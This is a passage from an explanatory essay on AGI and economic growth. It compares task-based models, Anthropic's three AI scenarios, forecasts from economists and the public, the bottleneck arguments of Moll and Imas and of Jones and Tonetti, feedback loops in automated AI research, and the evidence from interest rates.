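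The low forecasts are poor evidence about what would happen if AGI arrived, because the formula behind them is reasonable only for small changes. It multiplies savings by today's spending shares, which doesn't work when machines take over most work, and it leaves out the extra capital that firms would build. Even with every task exposed and worth automating, Aghion and Bunel's values for *S* and λ give a gain of 23 percent over ten years, or about 2 percent a year. If AI did all human work for free, the formula would still give a gain of only 57 percent.

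### Three AI scenarios in one model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* adds capital, wages and unemployment to this kind of calculation. Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote it for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The model divides workers into cognitive workers, who make up 62 percent of the total and have management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else, whose work, such as construction, it treats as unaffected by AI. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

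Each scenario consists of a few assumptions about AI in 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (share of that work done with AI) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
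| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14 percent of tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Claude at work, and the adoption figure draws on Census Bureau surveys of American firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

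In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of cognitive work and no physical work in 2030, which is well short of AGI. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates expects AI to be capable of considerably more by then, although firms might not use all of that capability.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
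| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

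The productivity gains are much smaller than the GDP gains. MIT Stone Center converts them to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, so Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 is slightly above the 0.51 in the substantial scenario. In that scenario, productivity accounts for 3.1 points of the 8.3 percent GDP gain, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they get a smaller share of a larger economy. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay, and other workers gain about the same amount in total. Anthropic's paper estimates that fully compensating the cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, which is about as much as the United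 States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

The scenarios differ little until after 2027 because they share a starting point and both AI's abilities and its adoption follow S-shaped curves. By 2030, forecasts of annual growth could differ by 13 percentage points depending on the scenario.

### Faster AI or more disruptive AI?

The three scenarios differ in more than the pace of AI. In the faster ones, AI also replaces more workers instead of helping them, and creates less new work. The paper's equations can separate the effect of pace from the effect of these other two assumptions if displaced workers are assumed to find new jobs immediately. Below, "low displacement" uses the modest scenario's assumptions about worker replacement and new work, and "high displacement" uses the extreme scenario's.

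| Pace of AI | Displacement | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Low | +1.6% | +0.6% | 59% |
| Modest | High | +3.5% | −0.5% | 58% |
| Extreme | Low | +24% | +18% | 57% |
| Extreme | High | +43% | +6.5% | 45% |

GDP depends mainly on the pace of AI. Going from modest to extreme AI adds at least 22 percentage points, while going from low to high displacement adds 2 points if AI is modest and 19 if it is extreme. (The 43 percent is higher than the paper's 32 percent because this calculation assumes nobody spends time looking for a job.) Displacement matters more for how the gains are divided. If AI is extreme but mostly helps workers, average wages rise by 18 percent and labour keeps nearly all of its usual share of income. Knowing only when AI will reach a given level is therefore much more useful for forecasting GDP than pay.

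### Capital, wages and the price of compute

The results also depend on how readily the economy can add capital. The paper assumes that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If the supply increases by only 1 percent, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. If capital is available without limit at today's return, wages end up 30 percent above that path. GDP varies less across these assumptions, from 21 to 43 percent above the no-AI path.

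For average wages, the supply of capital therefore matters more than the choice of AI scenario. With the standard supply of capital, the average wage gain ranges only from 0.7 percent in the modest scenario to 9.7 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and Suh describe the same race between automation and capital, but with a much more powerful AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues assumed a fairly generous supply because investors around the world finance compute and companies can build it in a year or two. The rise in chip rents during 2026 suggests that supply may be tighter than they assumed, at least at first.

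How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers suffer mainly from lower wages or from unemployment. The standard assumption is that half of any gap between actual pay and the level that would keep everyone employed closes each year. In the extreme scenario, different assumptions give these results:

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|
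| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The prediction that nearly one in five cognitive workers will be unemployed is therefore no more reliable than the one-year figure. The evidence for that figure is mixed, because employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, but new hires' pay adjusts quickly. Even so, cognitive workers do badly in every row of the table.

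In the model, compute is ordinary capital, like trucks and office buildings, and all capital earns the same return. An economist using the model can represent cheaper chips only by raising the assumed productivity gain per task or by assuming that firms use AI for more tasks.

That is a serious limitation for studying compute prices, because in the extreme scenario AI does a task for 55 percent less than it would otherwise cost. In Epoch's software example, the tokens cost at least 97 percent less than the engineers, not counting the cost of checking the work. If AI did its work for free in the extreme scenario, the same equations (again with immediate job changes) would put GDP about 80 percent above the no-AI path instead of 43 percent, and average wages about 70 percent above it instead of 6.5 percent.

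Wages rise so much because the tasks left to humans become scarce. In Restrepo's model of the economy after AGI, cheap compute instead holds wages down. A falling price of compute could therefore help workers as a group for some years before AGI and hurt them afterwards.

Like other AI companies, Anthropic has an interest in making its products look important, and the use of Claude data to measure what AI can do reflects who published the paper. But scenarios with high unemployment are bad publicity, and the company put the model online so that anyone can change the assumptions. Bias is most likely in which scenarios the paper labels modest or extreme, since readers may take the middle one as a forecast.

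### What Americans expect

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic in August 2026 to see which scenario the public's beliefs resemble. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time AI saves, whether AI would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find jobs in new occupations.

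The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. Views varied widely. For example, 39 percent thought AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would. The researchers ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

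The researchers didn't ask Americans about GDP, so this result doesn't mean that they expect 5 percent growth. The model's other settings also came from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards that scenario. People gave much lower answers about their own jobs. From answers about the eight tasks, the researchers inferred that the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. The median answer about people's own working hours was 27 percent.

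The lower figure would mean that AI could affect about 17 percent of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario. Combining this figure with the survey's other median answers would cut the model's GDP gain by more than half. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are to AI, or know about parts of the work that a list of eight tasks leaves out.

### Forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

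Karger and colleagues took a different approach and asked people to forecast the economy directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave the probability that each of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030:

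- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer, and control robots that can help in any home or factory.

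The scenarios count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. They therefore include assumptions about the price of compute, since rapid progress means that AI already costs no more than a person for most tasks by 2030. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how much firms would use it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45 percent to slow and 13 percent to rapid. The public gave rapid progress 18 percent. AI specialists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62 percent, close to the economists' 61 percent. Surveys of AGI dates usually show much larger differences, but these questions stop at 2030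 and have only three possible answers.

Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* give some of the economists' median forecasts for 2050.

| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
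| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Labour share of income, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025, and economists expect it to be 61.5 percent in 2030 if AI progress is slow and about 59 percent if it is rapid. They expect the gap between those scenarios to be 4.2 percentage points by 2050, which Karger and colleagues estimate is roughly 10 million people. Economists expect the unemployment rate to barely change, which implies that they expect most people who lose work to AI to stop looking for jobs.

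Rapid progress adds only 1.3 percentage points to annual growth compared with slow progress. Other groups expected somewhat more growth under rapid progress, especially in the long run. Their median forecasts for annual growth in 2045 to 2049 were 4.0 percent among superforecasters, 4.5 percent among the public and 5.3 percent among AI specialists. All are far below the 18 or 30 percent in the models that include AGI.

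The five-year average exaggerates the contrast with Anthropic's scenarios, because AI has little time to affect the economy before 2029. Measured the same way, growth in Anthropic's model is about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.7 percent in the substantial one and 7.9 percent in the extreme one. The economists' forecast of 3.3 percent under rapid progress is still below the substantial scenario, even though the rapid-progress scenario assumes AI that can also do most physical work.

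Slow adoption seems to explain only part of this. Under rapid progress, the economists expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours by 2030. In Anthropic's scenarios, AI is involved in 12 percent of work in the substantial case and 30 percent in the extreme one. The measures aren't quite the same, since the share of working hours counts an hour with a little help from AI the same as an hour with a lot, and may leave out work that AI does alone. But the comparison suggests that the economists expect less output from a given amount of AI use, as well as less use than the technology would allow.

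These are careful forecasts from a narrow group. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. The survey pages also displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards historical growth rates.

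### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Karger and colleagues used the spread of the forecasts to test Cunningham's view that disputes about AI and growth are mostly disputes about how capable AI will become. Economists gave a low, middle and high estimate for each main outcome, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers turned each economist's estimates into a probability distribution and pooled them. They then divided the variance, a measure of the spread, by its source:

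| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 60.2% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement about the odds of each scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist being very unsure what would happen, rather than from disagreement between economists. Where they did disagree, it was almost entirely about AI's effects.

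The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent. Their growth forecasts are about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under the other scenarios, so moving from the lower probability to the higher one raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

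The method understates disagreement about pace. Economists gave low and high estimates only for rapid progress and overall, so the researchers had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Such differences of opinion are common. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent.

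Correcting for this wouldn't reverse the result. Moderate progress adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress, so disagreement over which of the two will happen accounts for roughly 1.6 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about pace would then explain about 2 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects about 14 percent, still a ratio of seven to one.

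The top category is a harder problem because it has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that only just meets the description of rapid progress, while another imagines AI far beyond it. Their growth forecasts will differ because they imagine different AI, but the calculation again counts this as a disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents' written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios. The most common departure was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

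The forecasts for 2050 can't show what AGI would do either, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. An economist who assumes slow progress until 2030 may still expect AGI by 2040, which would narrow the gap between the scenarios. Measuring the effect of AGI on growth in 2050 would require asking for forecasts of that year with and without AGI.

Cunningham and Karger's group may both be right, because they studied different disagreements. Cunningham compared published forecasts that assume anything from today's AI to full automation. Differences that large can easily account for most of the variation between forecasts, as they do for GDP in Anthropic's model. The economists Karger's group surveyed held fairly similar views about AI up to 2030, so most of their disagreement was about its effects, mainly how quickly firms will adopt it and which bottlenecks will remain.

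The survey ended in February 2026, and its probabilities are probably out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours that month, which was already close to the slow scenario's standard for coding in 2030. A separate panel of experts surveyed that February gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

If the economists raised their probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.8 percent a year. News that AGI is coming sooner will therefore do little to change most economists' forecasts for 2030 unless it also changes their views on how AI affects growth.

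## Would early AGI bring fast growth, or would bottlenecks prevent it?

Someone can expect AGI soon and still forecast fairly modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a better baseline for advanced economies, at least double the current rate. Amodei has talked of 10 to 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30 percent or more.

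Moll and Imas advise forecasters to think first about how rich society will be. An economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it grows tenfold in that time and a hundredfold in 30 years. Checking the implied wealth can expose careless forecasts, but it is weak grounds for rejecting careful ones because our sense of what is plausible comes from a world in which growth depended on human workers.

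Moll has also bet on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho pay $240,000 if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they collect $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll's side is the better one for anyone who puts the chance of such a year below 20 percent. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15.4 percent GDP growth in 2030, would be almost exactly at the 15 percent threshold after subtracting population growth. Moll could win and still be wrong about growth, since 12 percent growth in a year or explosive growth in 2036 wouldn't count.

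### Five conditions for an explosion

Moll and Imas point out that textbook growth theory allows explosive growth, but they argue that it would require five things at once: fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough customers and investment, no cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain, and automated research that makes technology advance explosively.

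Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Steam engines added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for twenty years and 0.38 points a year for another twenty, raising productivity by about 12 percent over the forty years.

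This history is good evidence about today's AI models, which need people to fit them into a business, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could do much of that work itself and help new firms compete with those that are slow to adopt it. However, AGI couldn't cancel a ten-year contract or make a regulator approve its use sooner.

The condition about spending matters because GDP growth is roughly the average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose AI makes half of the economy grow 20 percent a year while the other half, perhaps nursing and live music, grows 1 percent. GDP grows 10.5 percent at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the halves is 0.5, the fast half becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to a fifth in about eight years. GDP growth is then 4.8 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, even though the fast half is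 still growing 20 percent a year.

Farming's share of GDP fell similarly, from 90 percent before mechanisation to 0.8 percent, according to Inference Magazine. Moll and Imas list several things that could keep attracting spending while machines do little of the work: messy jobs, services in which customers value the person, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. Messy jobs would stop being a bottleneck if AGI could do them well and cheaply, but the other two could remain.

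Firms also invest only if they expect customers. If wages fall and the owners of capital save most of their extra income, new machines could stand idle. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that few studies of AI examine what people will want the higher productivity for. The spread of broadband, which gave people something new to buy, added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Weak demand could cause a recession, but it seems unlikely to hold growth down for 15 years, because owners who expect high returns will order more machines, which adds to demand, and governments can give people money to spend.

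Cyberattacks look like the least important of the five bottlenecks. If the whole economy stopped for a week, it would lose about 2 percent of a year's output. Cutting growth from 15 to 10 percent would take more than two such weeks in a year, and the damage would have to get worse every year to keep growth that low. Attacks could do more harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems.

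Moll and Imas's requirement that all five conditions hold makes fast growth sound less likely than it may be. AI that can automate the whole economy can presumably automate research too, so the conditions would tend to hold or fail together. If each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would then be higher than the 17 percent it would be if they were independent. Full automation might also produce fast growth without faster technological progress, because machines could build more machines.

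### How high is the ceiling?

The limit that bottlenecks put on output is easy to calculate in the task model. Suppose all tasks have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and people do everything at the start. AI then does a share *s* of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free, while only people can do the rest. Output rises by at most these factors:

$$\frac{1}{1-s}\ \text{if workers can't change tasks},\qquad \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}\ \text{if they can}$$

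The automated tasks no longer limit output, which gives the factor of 1/(1−*s*). If the displaced workers then spread over the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/(1−*s*) times as many people, and output rises by the same factor again.

| Tasks AI does for free | Ceiling if workers can't move | Ceiling if workers move | Extra annual growth if workers move and output gets there in 5 years | The same in 20 years |
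|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.04 times | 15% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 44% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 151% | 26% |

Automating 30 percent of tasks can therefore roughly double output. That doubling would take 3.8 years at 20 percent annual growth, or 20 years at 3.5 percent, so the same ceiling on output is consistent with forecasts of both explosive and modest growth.

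The formula also shows that Moll and Imas's baseline, in which the economy doubles in 15 years, requires little automation. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would make the economy 35 percent larger by then, so AI would have to make it only another 49 percent larger. Automating 18 percent of tasks at no cost would be enough if workers could move, or 33 percent if they couldn't. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years would require automating at least 43 percent of tasks, even if workers could move freely.

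Cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy by wages. An AGI that did only this work could in principle support growth of about 15 percent a year for 15 years, including the ordinary 2 percent, but only if every displaced office worker found useful physical work. If none did, the limit would be about 8 percent a year. For an early AGI without good robots, double-digit growth could therefore depend on retraining.

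### Weak links since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a stricter elasticity of 0.3 and call bottlenecks of this kind "weak links". For example, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

With that elasticity, free and unlimited AI for roughly all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 19 percent (the draft rounds this to 18). Conversable Economist reports the same figure from Jones's article, in which he expects the gain to take a few decades.

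The 19 percent gain assumes that nothing else changes. If cognitive workers are half of all workers and they all move to the remaining human jobs, the same equations give a gain of 48 percent. If capital also becomes unlimited, output rises 3.2-fold. The 19 percent figure is therefore a fair estimate of what AI would add by itself, but a poor estimate of how much output would grow once people and investors had responded.

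Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. A firm that automates a task at the break-even point gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in the US private business sector. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost.

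These estimates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks were automated in each decade. If automation was actually half as fast as those judgments imply, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

AI could also make the gains come much sooner. A machine that improves 3.6 percent a year faster than a worker takes 64 years to go from costing as much as the worker to costing a tenth as much. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch measured for a fixed level of performance, the same change takes 11 months. Even if the decline later slows, most of the gain from automating a task could come within a few years.

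Jones and Tonetti's simulations include automated research but still produce a slow acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last human tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model doesn't treat ideas about AI separately from other ideas, so AI in the model can't rapidly improve itself. Coey also doubts that past decades are a good basis for predicting what AI will do. The computer-industry simulation doesn't address the first objection, but it partly addresses the second by assuming much faster automation than the economy as a whole has ever had.

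Some jobs may stay human for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples are running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. One scenario assumes that such jobs are 5 percent of tasks, that AI does the rest for free, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Output could then rise 3.6-fold if workers stayed where they were and 72-fold if everyone moved to those jobs. An economy could grow 20 percent a year for 23 years before reaching the 72-fold limit. A small share of human work therefore limits how rich the economy can become, but it doesn't by itself prevent decades of very fast growth.

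Automation itself could also be slow if firms need data to automate tasks, as Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly in the long run. But when they add capital accumulation, growth still becomes explosive, while wages stagnate.

### Labour that companies can build

Faster growth in these models comes mainly from treating workers as something companies can produce. Today a firm that keeps adding machines without adding people gains less from each new machine. If a machine can do everything a person can, each new one also adds labour, so the gains no longer shrink. Potlogea and Ho call this the main lesson of the research on explosive growth.

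Growth still isn't automatically fast. Once machines do all the work and technology stays the same, the growth rate is

$$g = iB - \delta$$

where *i* is the share of output invested, *B* is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output and loses 6 percent of its capital a year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, roughly what it does now, the economy grows only 2.3 percent a year. If it produces a dollar, growth is 19 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machine workers that are cheap compared with what they produce, or owners who reinvest far more than people do today.

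*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself, using US data on what each industry buys from the others. With full automation and no other new technology, an economy that concentrated on the industries most useful for making more machines could double in about a year.

Factories that make equipment are only a small part of today's economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production, a rough measure of the size of the economy, couldn't double in the first two years after full automation but could within about four, which is growth of 19 percent a year. The calculation assumes that household consumption stays constant and everything else goes into investment.

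In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks that Damon Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if it did everything it could to expand, whereas households, voters and planning authorities would want some of the resources for other things. Such growth would also require machines that can do physical work.

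### When AI improves the research that improves AI

Automated research could make machines cheaper and more productive while companies build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. Progress in one research field helps others (better software helps design better chips, for example), and higher output pays for more research. Both loops are counteracted by new ideas getting harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

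A simplified version with a single technology, *A*, shows what this condition means:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\,\theta_T+\theta_E-\beta}$$

The left side is the technology's growth rate. A 1 percent rise in *A* makes further progress β percent harder. It also raises research effort by $\theta_T$ percent through the technological loop and by $\theta_E$ percent through the economic loop. Growth accelerates if $\theta_T+\theta_E$ is greater than β.

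For example, if β is 1.5 and $\theta_T$ is 1, the technological loop is too weak to cause an explosion on its own. If $\theta_E$ is 0.3, growth slows by 13 percent each time the technology doubles. If it is 0.7, growth speeds up by 15 percent instead. In the second case, if the first doubling takes five years, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 39 years, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an explosion soon.

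Davidson and colleagues' own simulation is much faster. With settings that follow recent trends in AI progress, it reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years of fully automating software research, and it needs only 5 percent automation in other sectors. This contradicts Moll and Imas's claim that an explosion requires fast automation throughout the economy from the start. If companies fully automated AI research at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date, the model would reach its singularity by the end of 2034, a year after Moll's bet closes. Growth would have to pass 15 percent some time before the singularity.

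Inference Magazine raises the most practical objection, which is that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not short of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times more compute. Automated researchers would have to run on the same chips. If they took half of the compute available for experiments, that guess implies research would slow to 62 percent of its former pace. Their ideas would then have to make each unit of experimental compute about 1.6 times as productive to restore that pace.

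Automated AI researchers could make more progress with a limited supply of chips by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them on fewer chips. The objection that chips are scarce therefore doesn't show that these researchers can't speed up progress, only that they would have to use chips more efficiently. The shortage also makes the economic loop more important, because higher revenue pays for more chips, though construction delays slow this loop.

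Outside AI research, much of the delay comes from physical work. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments that laboratories can run to limit progress in chips, robotics and medicine. An AI system may propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but researchers still have to test them on patients. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Their critics doubt that automation can advance that fast in laboratories and clinical trials.

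Inference Magazine forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. This forecast accounts for AI that people can trust with long tasks, yet it is still well short of explosive growth. The low end would fit Moll and Imas's baseline.

### What an arrival date would settle

If AGI arrived in 2030 and could also do physical work, it would show that machines can do the messy jobs that Moll and Imas list. It would also rule out Jones and Tonetti's slowest scenario, at least as a prediction about what machines can do. An AGI limited to cognitive work would settle much less, because the economy could still run short of bricklayers and nurses.

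If either kind of AGI arrived, forecasters would still not know how fast firms would adopt it, how much of their income owners would reinvest, or which jobs customers and governments would keep for people. They would also not know how strong the research loops would be, because AI that could do every researcher's job might still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

Starting beliefs may matter as much as any of this. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they began with different views of how the world changes. Someone who starts from a century and a half of roughly 2 percent US growth needs far more evidence to expect 20 percent than someone who starts from the Industrial Revolution. Potlogea and Ho consider confidence on either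 side unjustified, and give as extreme examples a chance below 1 percent, or above 99 percent, that growth above 30 percent a year is possible this century.

Even a decade of GDP figures after AGI might not end the dispute, because the two sides could disagree about what the figures mean. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income level. Without those conditions, a future with slower GDP growth can easily be the better one to live in. If an economy doubled its energy production in four years while holding consumption constant, it would grow very fast, but its households would be no better off until the investment raised consumption.

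## Do expectations of AGI change the economy before it arrives?

Households, investors and companies plan for the future they expect, so a widespread belief that AGI is near should change the economy years before it arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that such a belief would raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die. If that is right, government bond prices provide evidence about whether investors expect AGI soon.

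### The interest-rate argument

Suppose a household lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate *r*, meaning the rate after inflation. An extra dollar matters less to people who are already richer. Economists usually assume that each 1 percent rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth η percent less, where η is the same measure of risk aversion as in Korinek and Suh's growth formula. If consumption grows at rate *g*, a dollar next year is worth about η*g* less than a dollar now. It is worth a further ρ less because people are impatient. Households lend only if the interest makes up for both losses, so

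$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, growth of 1 percent per person gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A risk of extinction raises the rate in the same way as impatience, because lenders value repayment less if they may not live to spend it. A 2 percent annual chance of extinction adds about 2 percentage points. The extinction argument describes behaviour less convincingly, since people who fear extinction still have to repay their debts if they survive.

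The formula assumes that everyone is certain about future growth, and doubt shrinks the effect a lot. If growth stays at 1 percent, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years and nothing before then is worth $55 today. If growth jumps to 30 percent after 20 years, the bond is worth only $4.50, a yield of 10.9 percent a year. Investors who think the two outcomes equally likely would pay the average, about $30, for a yield of 4.1 percent. If they gave the jump a 10 percent chance, the yield would be 2.3 percent, a third of a percentage point above the yield with no jump. Bond yields could therefore show that investors are confident of explosive growth, but a belief that it has a one-in-ten chance would be almost impossible to detect.

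To test whether growth expectations raise interest rates, Chow and colleagues needed good measures of real rates. Earlier studies mostly subtracted a forecast based on past inflation from ordinary interest rates. In September 2023 this method would have overstated expected inflation in the United States, giving about 3.7 percent when professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, along with ten-year forecasts of inflation and growth from surveys covering 89 countries, and adjusted for the risk that governments would default.

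Across the countries studied, real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth, and tended to rise when those expectations rose. Higher ten-year real rates were also followed by faster growth. The researchers then tested for cause and effect using unexpected changes in patenting, which should affect growth expectations but not interest rates directly, and again found a positive link. This is decent evidence that the relationship holds for ordinary changes in growth. None of these countries has ever expected 30 percent growth, so applying the result to AGI relies on the theory.

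### Real rates in late 2026

In a January 2023 post, written before their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it.

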